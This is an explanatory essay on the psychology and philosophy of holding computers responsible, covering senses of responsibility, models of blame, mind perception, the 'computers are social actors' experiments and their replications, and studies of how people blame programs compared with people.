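# Why people hold computers responsible, and why they judge people and machines by different standards

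## What it means to hold someone or something responsible

Psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars study responsibility for harm that involves computers, from office software to chatbots and self-driving cars. People often blame a computer when something goes wrong, yet most deny that a computer can be moral, and they tend to judge a machine by a different standard than a person who makes the same mistake. These attitudes are puzzling partly because "responsible" has several meanings that speakers easily confuse.

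Two invented cases help separate the meanings. A company is hiring an accountant, and a woman with the right licence and ten years of experience applies. In the first case, one of the company's recruiters reads her application, wrongly concludes that she lacks the experience, and rejects her. In the second, a screening program processes the application and makes the same error. The company bought the program from a developer and put it into use, which makes the company the program's deployer. In both cases, the applicant loses her chance at the job and gets an identically worded letter.

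### Four senses of one word

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah G. Johnson quotes in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job (role responsibility). He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his conduct caused it, though he always held the winter storms responsible (causal responsibility). The doctors considered him responsible for his actions because he was sane (capacity responsibility). The courts held him responsible, meaning liable, for the negligence and the deaths (liability responsibility).

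Causal responsibility requires the least. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. It need not be the only cause or the main one. The recruiter, the program and the manager who bought the program all meet this test, as would a power cut that wiped half the applicant's file. Because even storms and broken valves can be causally responsible, agreeing that "the computer caused it" does little to establish that the computer is responsible in any other sense.

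Role responsibility covers what a position requires of whoever fills it. The recruiter's job includes reading applications carefully, and both law and ordinary decency impose duties on him while he does it. The program has a function too, but Porter and colleagues distinguish tasks from duties. An AI system can have the task of sorting applications, they argue, but only a person or an institution can have a duty to treat applicants fairly.

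A person or company is liable when the law will punish them or make them pay. A merely mistaken rejection may break no law. If it did breach a legal duty, the applicant could bring a claim against the company, and in some circumstances against the recruiter, but not against the program, because, as Porter and colleagues point out, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. Liability does not always require fault. In Johnson's example, a manufacturer under strict liability may owe compensation for a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe.

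The remaining kind is capacity-responsibility, which is the subject of most of the dispute about machines. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, describes it as the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, reason about what to do in light of them, and control one's conduct accordingly. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces the underlying idea back at least to Aristotle. People take for granted that a normal adult recruiter has this ability, but they disagree about whether a program could have it. Porter and colleagues say it could not, because AI systems are not voluntary actors and cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. That reason is open to challenge, since philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people can choose otherwise in the sense required.

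### When blame is deserved

Someone is morally responsible for an action when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be morally responsible for what it does. Philosophers disagree about the details, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it. She must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences. She must also have been free to choose.

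Each condition gives the recruiter a possible defence. If the page listing the applicant's experience never reached him, he could not have known about it. If his manager ordered him to reject everyone who applied after Tuesday, he had little freedom to do otherwise. According to Porter and colleagues, when someone meets the conditions, the outcome is his doing and others may reasonably ask for his reasons. But he deserves resentment, punishment or a demand for apology only if he also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. A recruiter who read attentively and made an understandable slip therefore owes the applicant an explanation, but perhaps deserves none of those harsher responses.

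Of these conditions, the program clearly meets only the causal one. Computing also makes the conditions harder to apply to the people involved. The Stanford entry describes American judges who relied on risk scores for parole and sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. A personnel manager who relies on a screening program is in much the same position. An essay on automated decisions at the Blog of the APA (2023) observes that it is difficult to make a clear case against any particular party, such as the deployer or the developer. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person seems to meet the conditions and the machine cannot bear the blame.

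### How people arrive at blame

Those conditions concern when blame is deserved. Psychologists study how people actually come to blame someone, and *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) offers one of the more detailed accounts, called the path model. The model does not use the term "responsibility". In an earlier chapter, *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (2012), the same three psychologists called responsibility "a hopelessly equivocal concept", noting that researchers had used the word to mean causality, foreknowledge, intention, wrongfulness, obligation and sometimes blame itself.

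The path begins when someone notices an event that violates a norm, such as a qualified applicant's rejection. The observer then asks whether an agent caused it. If not, the observer may be angry or sad but has no agent to blame. If so, the observer asks whether the agent caused it intentionally, and the next step depends on the answer.

Suppose the recruiter knew that the applicant was qualified and rejected her on purpose. The observer then considers his reasons. The observer blames him most if he disliked her accent, and less if he had learned that the job was about to be eliminated and wanted to spare her a pointless move across the country.

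If the recruiter instead misread the file, the observer doesn't consider his reasons, because he had none for making the mistake. The observer asks whether he should have prevented the error (obligation) and whether he could have (capacity). Capacity includes being able to foresee the harm and to avert it. It comes in degrees, so the observer makes some allowance for a recruiter who has four hundred applications to read in an afternoon.

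Experiments support the model's emphasis on intention. Malle and colleagues cite work in which people gave some blame to agents who foresaw a harm and failed to prevent it, and much more to those who caused it deliberately. The order of the steps is more open to dispute. In rival accounts, people blame first and work out the offender's state of mind afterwards. Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the path model, that the process may run in both directions and repeat as people imagine how things might have gone otherwise. If blame can change a person's view of what caused the harm, then someone who cannot bring himself to blame a program may also come to see it as less of a cause.

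An early step on this path is a problem for the screening program. People may see a thing as an agent of some sort just because it moves by itself and reacts to events, but in their 2012 chapter Malle and colleagues count an agent as eligible for moral judgment only if it can understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them. A five-year-old meets this test but a one-year-old does not. When the thing that did the damage fails the test, people can still blame someone else. If a dog bites a child in the park, they blame the owner, who should have kept it on a leash and could have. An applicant might likewise blame the company for using a screening program on her application without having anyone check the results.

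She might also just be furious at the program without blaming it. People can be angry at the weather, or angry without knowing why, but blame needs grounds. Malle and colleagues observe that a person can call an act wrong and decline to explain, but that it would be socially unacceptable to say a man deserves blame and then offer no reason. Shouting at a screen is therefore weak evidence that the person shouting blames the computer.

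### Seeing a mind

An observer has to see someone as having a mind to ask whether they meant a harm or could have foreseen it. Psychologists call this mind perception, which means seeing mental capacities in a person or thing, whether or not it has them.

The standard account comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which draws on 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, a man in a persistent vegetative state and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey presented all 78 possible pairs of characters and asked the same question about each, either which character had more of a certain capacity, such as feeling pain, or which one the respondent would judge more favourably or harshly in some respect. Based on the answers, the 18 capacities fell into two groups. Experience covers capacities to feel, such as hunger,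 fear, pain and joy, and agency covers capacities to think and act, such as self-control, memory and planning. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience.

Agency and experience went with different moral judgments. Respondents' judgments of which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. Their judgments of how painful it would be to harm a character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. Agency, then, goes with being answerable for one's actions, and experience with being someone others can wrong. These correlations are across 13 characters, though, and only one was a machine.

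Later work has complicated the two-part scheme. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that agency and experience may describe how people tell different beings apart rather than how they divide up mental life itself. According to the literature review in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), studies have found one, two or three dimensions, and people generally see less mind in AI systems than in living things. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) still uses the two-part scheme as its starting point for studying how people see AI companions.

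People can attribute some agency to a machine without holding it responsible. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies from chatbots, gave chatbots an average rating of 3.77 for agency but only 2.53 for having control over, and responsibility for, their own decisions and the consequences. The scores come from separate sets of questions, so the size of the gap means little, but the participants' explanations are more informative. About 39% reasoned that a chatbot is programmed code, a tool that cannot act independently, and about 30% that it is a machine without consciousness, incapable of real understanding or moral responsibility.

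### Resentment and management

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), the philosopher P. F. Strawson approaches responsibility through feelings such as resentment. If someone steps on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but only the contempt makes you feel a particular kind of resentment. Resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference that an act shows.

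Excuses affect resentment in two ways. Some, such as "he didn't know" and "he was pushed", change how the victim sees the injury but still treat the person who caused it as someone who can generally be held responsible. Others, such as "he's only a child", change how the victim sees the person. Strawson calls the ordinary stance towards other people, with its resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, the attitude of participation. He contrasts it with the objective attitude, which treats the other person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson writes that one can fight with a person seen this way, but not quarrel with him.

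This distinction does not neatly separate people from machines. The applicant can resent the recruiter, and forgive him if he explains himself, while the company can correct the program, retrain it or switch it off. But Strawson also holds that people can take the objective attitude towards perfectly normal adults for a while, as a matter of policy or to escape the strain of involvement. An employer does this when studying recruiters as a source of error rates. Some feelings about machines do not fit the distinction either. *Rage Against the Machine*, by Elizabeth Cargile Williams on the Blog of the APA, describes her being incensed by a supermarket checkout that keeps calling for an attendant, and resenting an app for its notifications. Williams places such reactions in a third stance, which is more involved than the objective one but still grants the machine no responsibility or moral standing.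 It lacks the mutual reasoning of human relationships, in which participants can argue over the norms that bind them. Williams found that ChatGPT could only play-act at this, though her finding concerned the chatbots of the time and may hold less well for later systems.

### Two standards

We can say that people judge a recruiter, who has to answer for himself, by a different standard from a program, which someone has to fix.

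Under the juridical standard, we judge an agent by what it knew, what it intended and whether it took reasonable care, and we consider its excuses, as a court does with a person. Hart writes in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* that in all advanced legal systems, liability to punishment for serious crimes depends partly on mental conditions. These are easiest to state as excuses, such as that the accused was unconscious or was mistaken about what his movements would cause. Under this standard, the recruiter's error could be malicious, careless or innocent, and the applicant cannot tell which from the letter. She needs to know what he saw and what he was trying to do.

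The computational standard judges a system by whether it worked correctly and what it caused, without considering guilt. The program gave the wrong output for this application, and we still need to find out why, how often this happens and how it harms applicants. A missing page gives the recruiter an excuse and may clear him entirely. It can also help an engineer find out why the program failed, but the program's output is still wrong.

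The labels "juridical" and "computational" are not settled terms in the literature, and the contrast between them does not line up exactly with the one between people and machines. Courts do not always apply the juridical standard, since strict liability makes a company pay regardless of what anyone there knew or intended. And an applicant may wonder whether the program meant to treat her unfairly. Still, participants in the studies behind the 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines* judged people more harshly than machines in scenarios involving unfairness, and the intentions they attributed to each explained most of that difference.

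## The claim that people treat computers as social actors

In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford University argued that people treat computers socially in less obvious ways than shouting at a screen, mostly without noticing that they do it. The idea is called "computers are social actors", after the title of a 1994 paper by Nass, Steuer and Tauber, and a lot of later research on chatbots and robots starts from it.

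The 1994 claim is that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another, while knowing that a computer has no feelings or intentions. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) describes users who behave "as if" computers warranted human treatment, while knowing that computers don't warrant it. The claim is about conduct and does not imply that anyone thinks a computer is a person.

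In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew on 35 studies to make the bolder claim that people's dealings with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural, just like interactions in real life". They said this holds for everyone, including technology experts. But people could apply some social rules to computers some of the time without relating to them just as they do to other people. Several later findings count against the bolder claim but not against this weaker one.

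Nass and Moon (2000) offered an explanation in *Machines and Mindlessness*, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of mindlessness. People act mindlessly, in Langer's sense, when something in a situation triggers an old habit or category and they follow it without considering what makes this situation different. A computer that uses words, takes turns and does a job that people usually do, such as tutoring, triggers habits that the user formed with people. In one of their examples, which is unrelated to manners, two television sets showed the same news segments. Viewers thought the set labelled as a news specialist showed better news than the one labelled as a generalist, without considering how a television set could specialise.

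Reeves and Nass had already called people's social responses to computers automatic, and traced them to brains that evolved when anything that acted socially was a person. Nass and Moon added the comparison with other mindless behaviour, and argued that neither anthropomorphism (a sincere belief that the machine is like a human) nor deliberate social behaviour could explain the results.

### The original experiments

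The Stanford researchers would take an experiment on how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and run the experiment again.

The best-known case concerns politeness. If a teacher asks you how her lesson went, you will probably answer more kindly than if someone else asks. To test whether people are as polite to computers, Reeves and Nass sat 22 people, one at a time, in front of a black-and-white computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about Americans (for instance, that 30% of teenagers kiss on the first date), gave a test, marked the answers and displayed a message saying that the computer had done a great job. Half the participants then rated the session on the same computer, and half on another one across the room.

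Those who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives. Their ratings also varied less, as one would expect if they were all being polite. Afterwards, every participant denied changing an evaluation to be polite to a computer. Nass (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, reported two further versions with 30 people each, one using text and the other using voices. Both added a group who answered on paper, and this group also gave lower ratings than those who answered on the computer that had taught them.

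Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether 40 people applied gender stereotypes to talking computers. The voice was the only hint of gender, and participants showed all three stereotypes tested. For example, they rated a female-voiced computer as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and a male-voiced one as more knowledgeable about computers. Nass and Moon's review, as quoted in the blog post *treating things like people*, says that both men and women found a computer that evaluated others to be less friendly when it had a female voice.

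This result complements the politeness experiment because a wish to be nice cannot explain it. But it is weaker evidence that people treat the computer as a social actor, since listeners can apply a stereotype to the sound of a voice whether or not they treat anything as the speaker.

For the teamwork experiment, Nass and colleagues had 56 students rank 12 items, such as a flashlight and a pistol, by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. Each student then discussed the items with a computer. The experimenters used a fixed formula to generate the computer's ranking from the student's, so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. They told some students that they and the computer formed the "blue team", and told the others that they were individuals working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the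 computer, and the other half that only their own work would count.

Students who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more like its teammates, found its information better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its suggestions. The team name had no detectable effect. For the change in rankings, the F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 10.80 for the shared evaluation and 0.23 for the name.

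These results fit the claim only partly. Nass and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which badges and a labelled room were enough to make people favour messages from their own team, but in this case the effect did not carry over to computers. They suggest that a team name may work only where it makes people feel that they depend on each other. A student whose evaluation depends on the computer's also has a practical, non-social reason to listen to it, although that would not explain why she finds it friendlier.

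Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people apply to computers the rule that they should help those who have helped them. They assigned 76 people to four groups. A computer appeared to search the web for each participant and returned either very useful or mediocre information. In a supposedly unrelated task, participants could then do as many or as few colour comparisons as they liked to help a computer build a palette that matched human perception. People who had received useful information did an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had provided it. People who had received equally useful information but had then moved to an identical second computer did only 5.9.

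Poor help had the opposite effect, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation. People who had received mediocre information made more mistakes when they stayed with the same computer than when they moved to another.

### Rival explanations

Reeves and Nass found that even people who used computers every day, many of whom also programmed, were polite to a computer. They chose these participants because people who write programs should be the least likely to be polite if politeness depends on thinking the computer has a mind. The result is decent evidence that the politeness does not come from a naive belief that the computer has feelings. It is weaker evidence against a vaguer belief, because people can credit a machine with some mental capacities and not others, and Reeves and Nass did not measure how much of a mind each participant thought the computer had.

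People who are polite to a computer do not seem to be directing their politeness at its programmer. If they were, they should treat two computers alike when they think one person programmed both. The participants did assume a single programmer, yet they were kinder when they answered on the computer that had taught them. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the idea more directly. They gave everyone an identical interaction, but told some people that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmer. The two groups responded differently, which they should not have done if computer users normally have the programmer in mind.

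People might also just be playing along. Reeves and Nass describe a congressional hearing on television violence at which the entertainer Shari Lewis's hand puppet, Lamb Chop, made a statement, and a senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with it. They take the question as a sign that people respond socially first and think afterwards, but the senator may equally have been going along with the act. However, people who are knowingly playing along should be able to say so, and none of the participants in the politeness experiments said they were, or guessed that the experiment was about politeness.

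People can follow a convention for years without thinking about it, so following one is different from pretending. For example, they sign letters to strangers "best wishes" without wishing anything in particular. If politeness to computers is also a convention, it should depend on what is customary with each kind of machine and change when customs do.

The mindlessness account also predicts that social responses will be strongest when people are tired or distracted, and will weaken when people have reason to think about what they are dealing with. If the evolutionary explanation behind it is also right, these responses should not fade in a few decades, because brains do not change that fast.

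Reeves and Nass warn that people cannot observe their own social responses to computers and that researchers should be suspicious of what users say. Yet they reject make-believe as an explanation largely because nobody reported it. People who can be polite to a computer without knowing it may also be able to pretend without knowing it. Reeves and Nass make a better case against the programmer explanation, because it rests mainly on how participants treated two computers that they thought had the same programmer, and Sundar and Nass's experiment does not depend on self-knowledge at all.

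### Later tests

The Stanford method can show that people apply a social rule to computers, but not that they apply it as strongly as they do to other people. Showing that requires comparing a computer with a person in the same experiment. Schechtman made this comparison in conversation and found that people behaved differently when they thought their partner was a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) kept an interviewer's behaviour the same and changed only whether it was labelled as a human or a computer. Participants made more effort to engage or appease the interviewer when they believed it was human. Both findings count against the claim that interactions with computers are "just like interactions in real life", but neither rules out a weaker social response to computers.

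Some studies failed to find even the weaker response. Chiasson (2004) tested praise, team formation and politeness in children and found little evidence of the effects, although Reeves and Nass had expressly included children in their claim. In *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) tried to repeat the reciprocity result with 54 students. The helpful program seemed to search 647 database entries for 22 seconds, and its users scored 47 out of 50 on a survival task. The unhelpful one searched 89 entries in about two seconds, and its users scored 13. The program's helpfulness had no significant relationship to how many colour-ranking favours the students then did for the computer.

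In this experiment, the more agreeable students did fewer favours for the helpful computer, although agreeable people usually return favours more readily than others. Gerritsen and colleagues excluded seven students who had done far more favours than everyone else. They also had no group that switched to a second computer, so they did not repeat the comparison Fogg and Nass relied on.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) carried out the first direct replication of the politeness experiment. Heyselaar followed the original scripts, even having the computer call itself "this computer" and never "I", and tested 132 people in the Netherlands, whereas the 1994 comparison used 20.

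| | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, 1994 study | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Average rating, replication | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings, 1994 study | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Spread of ratings, replication | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a machine socially while it is unfamiliar and stop once they are used to it. The original participants used computers daily, but for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and then praised itself was new to them. If Heyselaar is right, the evolutionary explanation must be wrong, or at least badly incomplete.

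The effect may also never have been very large. With ten people in each condition, only a big difference is likely to reach statistical significance, so significant results from small experiments tend to overestimate the effect. The Stanford researchers did find the same pattern several times, which is some evidence that it was real. Heyselaar's sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so it could easily have missed a small one.

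Heyselaar also suggests that the participants may have been polite on both computers. People now tend to assume that computers share everything through the cloud, so someone who moves to a computer in the next room may not feel that she is giving her opinion of the first one in private. The averages are compatible with this, since both groups in the replication gave ratings close to those of the polite group in 1994 and well above those of the candid group. A comparison across two countries and nearly thirty years can't settle the matter, but it does make it less certain that people are no longer polite to computers than the replication's matching scores suggest.

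Support for the gender result is also mixed. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024), 85 American students learned facts about relationships and technology from a "TutorBot" with a synthetic voice. The voice's gender made no difference to what the students remembered or how they rated the tutor. But they rated voices with a Spanish accent as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful than voices with an American one, though accent made little difference to how well they remembered the facts.

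This does not fit well with the idea that people have stopped responding socially to computers. One possible explanation is that people apply their current prejudices to machines, and that prejudices about gender have weakened since 1997 while those about accents have not. But Jones and Zellou also cite a 2020 experiment in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likeable and less competent than a male-voiced one, so the gender stereotype may not have weakened much. Students may also have taken the accent as a sign of low-quality speech software, in which case they were judging the software as a product.

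Research on conversational AI has so far revised the theory more than it has tested it. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026), a study of how people talk to large language models, argues, but does not show, that Heyselaar's result should not extend to chatbots, because they are still new and give stronger social cues than desktop computers did. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026), an experiment with openly labelled AI sources of health information, starts from a similar premise. Labelling a source as AI does not remove its voice or manner, though it may change how people interpret them.

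Another revision is closer to the idea of convention. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) summarises it as the view that people who spend a lot of time with chatbots and similar systems gradually learn separate habits for dealing with them, which replace the habits they brought from interacting with people. Someone might then thank a chatbot because people usually talk to chatbots that way.

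*One size fits all?* (2026) tested the claim more directly, using robots. It adapted a measure of social mindfulness, which looks at whether people who choose first leave others a choice. Participants were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers changed the setting and objects to suit a robot. This is evidence against the claim that people treat robots just like humans, but again it doesn't show that people have no social responses to them.

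The novelty account would be fairly easy to test on chatbots. Researchers could ask some users to rate a chatbot's work in the chat and others to rate it on a separate form, and repeat the experiment every year or two. Heyselaar would expect any gap between the two sets of ratings to shrink as chatbots become ordinary, while Reeves and Nass would expect it to stay.

### From politeness to responsibility

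Even a lasting gap would not show that people hold chatbots responsible for anything. People say hello to babies and apologise to cats they have stepped on without holding either responsible. The computer in the politeness experiments had also done nothing wrong, so nobody had any reason to blame it.

One of Reeves and Nass's claims comes closer to blame. They argue that when a computer breaks a social rule, people take offence and see it as socially incompetent rather than technically faulty. In one software project they mention, a bug made an on-screen character vanish, and users were upset because they felt it had left in anger. The users read a motive into a malfunction, which is a step towards judging a machine as they would a person. But this is a designers' anecdote, and the users seem to have worried that they had offended the character, which is the opposite of blaming it.

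Fogg and Nass's retaliation result comes even closer to punishment, since people did worse work for the computer that had failed them. A bad mood alone can't explain this, because people who had received equally poor help did better work on a different computer. But the result falls short of showing punishment, because someone who has just watched a computer return useless information may conclude that careful work for it is a waste of time. Fogg and Nass measured mistakes and mood, neither of which shows whether people thought the computer deserved worse treatment.

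The mindlessness account makes it harder to infer from people's politeness to computers that they also blame them. As Malle and colleagues argue, people who blame someone must be ready to give grounds. The participants in the politeness experiments had no grounds to give for their politeness, and disowned it when they heard about it. Researchers would therefore need to show that people stand by their blame when they have time to reflect and know what kind of system they are judging. Interviews in which students blamed computers, and experiments in which people blame a computer for their own failure, are closer to the question because they deal with fault.

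People who blame the screening program as they would blame a recruiter should also take excuses into account. They should blame it less if they learn that a page of the accountant's application never reached it, and more if they learn that it had recorded her ten years of experience. If neither fact changes their judgment, they probably mean only that the program doesn't work.

Researchers would also have to separate blame for the program from blame for the people behind it. Reeves and Nass had good reason to think that their participants were not being polite to a programmer. But a rejected applicant has far more reason to think about who built the program and who decided to use it, and she may say "I blame the computer" when she means the company. An experiment would need to describe what the developer and the company each did, let participants blame them as well as the program, and measure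 how much blame, if any, participants still assign to the program.

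## Whether people mean it when they blame a computer

Someone who says "it's the computer's fault" may mean only that the computer caused the harm, as a burst pipe might. She may be speaking figuratively, as people do when they say the printer hates them. Or she may sincerely think the computer deserves moral blame for what it did.

A speaker who blames a computer may be reporting a cause, using a figure of speech, or making a moral accusation. The words can be the same in all three cases, so researchers have to look at what else she says and does. If she is reporting a cause, she should point to the computer's part in the events when asked for her reasons, and she shouldn't care what the computer knew. If she is using a figure of speech, she should replace it with something more literal when she gets the chance. If she is making a moral accusation, she should give reasons that would count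 against a person, and she should blame the computer less when she hears a good excuse.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that large language models cannot be morally responsible, because they neither own their outputs as commitments nor act for reasons, and because randomness in their outputs does not amount to choice. If so, a person who blames a chatbot is mistaken, but she may still mean it.

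### The reasons students gave in 1995

In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) asked whether people who blame a computer sincerely see it as a moral agent or just borrow moral language. They interviewed 29 male undergraduates for an hour and a half each. The students were all studying computer science at a research university in California, so they knew better than most people what a program is.

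The students considered two cases. In one, a computer that administers radiation treatment makes an error and overdoses a cancer patient. In the other, a computer that rates job seekers makes an error and rejects a qualified worker. Each case had a version with no human involvement, one in which someone with little authority or expertise (a hospital orderly, for example) operated the computer, and one in which an expert with authority oversaw it.

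On average, 21% of the students, or about six of them, consistently blamed the computer. Neither the case nor the degree of human involvement made a significant difference. The interviewers also asked about the system's designer, its operator and the organisation's administrators, and compared the reasons students gave for blaming or not blaming each.

| | Computers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for blaming | Took part in the events that led to the harm (96%) | Fell short of a reasonable level of performance, for example through negligence (80%) |
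| Main reasons for not blaming | Lacks the agency that blame requires (97%) | Performed adequately (55%), or deferred to an authority (41%) |

This is early evidence that people use two standards. The students judged the people in the cases roughly by the juridical standard, as a court would. They hardly ever excused a computer for having done as well as anyone could expect. They either decided that it couldn't deserve blame or counted it as one of the causes of what happened. That is close to the computational standard, although the students didn't need to ask whether the computer had worked correctly, since both cases said that it had made an error.

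The reasons also suggest that the students who blamed the computer were mostly describing what caused the outcome. A computer can take part in events in the same way a burst pipe does, and taking part is only an early step in the path model of blame. Friedman and Millett drew a stronger conclusion from their results, that even some people who know computers well hold them at least partly responsible, and they advised designers to make it clear that a human is responsible for the consequences. The students may have meant that the computer was morally at fault and argued for it poorly, but their reasons give little sign of this.

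Many more students were willing to call the computer an agent of some kind than to blame it. Of the 29, 79% said computers can make decisions and 45% said they can have intentions. But the students used "decisions" in a weak sense. All those who said computers make decisions also said that these differ from human decisions. Nearly all the students, whether they said yes or no, explained their answer by saying that computers follow fixed rules or lack free will. One thought that following a strict algorithm still counted as deciding, while another thought that somebody else had already made the decisions and programmed them in.

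The students who credited computers with intentions could not explain why, although the interviewers pressed them as hard as they pressed the others. These students seem to have been using a figure of speech more than stating a belief. People get used to saying that a program "wants" a password, and may agree that computers have intentions without having thought about what that would mean.

These results may not hold for women or for people who have never written a program. Friedman and Millett tried to interview as many women as men, but too few women were studying the subject. The percentages in the table also count reasons rather than students, so the table's 96% comes from about six people answering similar questions several times. The reasons were also the hardest part to classify. A second scorer agreed with the original classification of 74% of the reasons, compared with 96% of the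 judgments about whether to blame. The contrast between computers and people is wide enough that some misclassification probably wouldn't erase it, but it needs testing on a larger and more varied sample.

### Blame without authority or skill

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, used a larger sample and separated the senses of "responsible" that the students may have treated as one. They ran two online experiments in the United States with about 200 people each. Participants read about real defendants from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk of reoffending. In one experiment, either an AI program or a human judge advised a second judge on whether to grant bail. In the other, the program or the human made the decision.

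Each participant read eight cases, half with a human and half with a program, and learned whether the defendant went on to commit another crime. They then rated a series of statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The table shows how many points higher they rated each statement when it was about a human. "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Statement | Advisor | Decision-maker |
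|---|---|---|
| Has the authority to do this | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Has the skills to do this | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Has this as its task | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Should ensure that it happens | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Should justify its advice or decision | 0.17 | −0.02 (n.s.) |
| Led to the outcome | 0.12 (n.s.) | 0.09 (n.s.) |
| Deserves blame | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| Deserves praise | 0.13 (n.s.) | 0.46 |
| Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 (n.s.) | −0.05 (n.s.) |

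Participants thought the program had less authority, less skill and less of an obligation than the human, but they blamed it about as much. We would normally blame a person less for a harm if they lacked the skill to prevent it and had less of a duty to do so. So participants probably blamed the program for some other reason, most likely its causal contribution, which they rated about the same as the human's. Their blame ratings were also more closely associated with ratings of causation than with ratings of authority or skill, and Lima and colleagues explain the similar blame by the similar causation.

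Participants praised human decision-makers considerably more than programs that made the same decisions, though they praised human and program advisors about equally. The difference for decision-makers is also evidence that people don't sincerely mean it as a moral judgment when they blame a program. If they thought that a program could deserve blame for a bad decision, they should also think that it could deserve credit for a good one. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may see no point in praising a machine but still feel an urge to blame someone or something for a harm.

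Participants blamed humans and AI programs to a similar degree, but blame and compensation were the forms of responsibility they assigned least to either. Much of the similarity may come from a reluctance to blame anybody for a bail decision. Participants also hardly distinguished a program from a judge on compensation, even though a program has no money, probably because they didn't expect compensation from a judge either.

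The cases also left out what the judge or the program knew and how carefully either had considered the defendant, so participants had little besides the outcome to go on, even when judging a human. The study shows that people will blame a program on roughly causal grounds when they have no others, but it can't show how they would judge the program if they learned that it had ignored a warning.

Participants agreed most strongly that the agent should justify its advice or decision, and they made little or no exception for the program. Asking someone for reasons is part of holding them responsible. But a defendant kept in jail has good reason to want an explanation from a program, whatever she thinks of its moral standing.

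### Whether blame follows the mind people see

If people blame machines as moral agents, those who see more of a mind in a machine should hold it more responsible. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* with 48 Japanese adults in their twenties. Each played a game for money against a human, a small robot and a computer, in random order.

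In each of ten rounds, each player chose either "I want more" or "I will give it over to my partner". If one player asked for more and the other gave way, the first got 100 yen and the second got 20 yen. If both gave way, neither got anything, and if both asked for more, each lost 10 yen. Every partner asked for more in six of the ten rounds, in a random order. The researchers falsely told the participants that earlier players had earned 500 yen on average, so everybody earned less than they expected. The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they and their partner had each caused the shortfall and how responsible each was for it.

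Participants rated the human partner's responsibility at 3.42 on average, the robot's at 3.02 and the computer's at 3.10, and these differences were not significant. They held themselves more responsible than they held any of the partners. For all three partners, people who thought the partner had caused more of the shortfall also held it more responsible, with correlations of at least 0.75.

The connection with perceived mind was weaker and less consistent. Participants held the robot more responsible the more they thought it could feel (a correlation of 0.34), but less responsible the more they thought it could plan and think (−0.43). The second result is the opposite of what one would expect from Gray and colleagues' survey, in which characters with more agency seemed to deserve more punishment. Kawai and colleagues suggest that when it is unclear who caused a failure, people assume that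 an intelligent robot did its part and that they made the mistake themselves. Someone whose own total differs from a calculator's may reason the same way.

For the computer, neither kind of perceived mind correlated significantly with responsibility. Kawai and colleagues infer that participants did not regard it as humanlike, which would fit the view that they called it responsible only in the sense that it caused the outcome. But the correlation between perceived feeling and responsibility was 0.28 for the computer, not far below the robot's 0.34, and an experiment with 48 people is too small to distinguish the two. Judgments of responsibility also closely followed judgments of cause when the partner was human, so a close link with cause does not by itself show that people were treating the computer differently.

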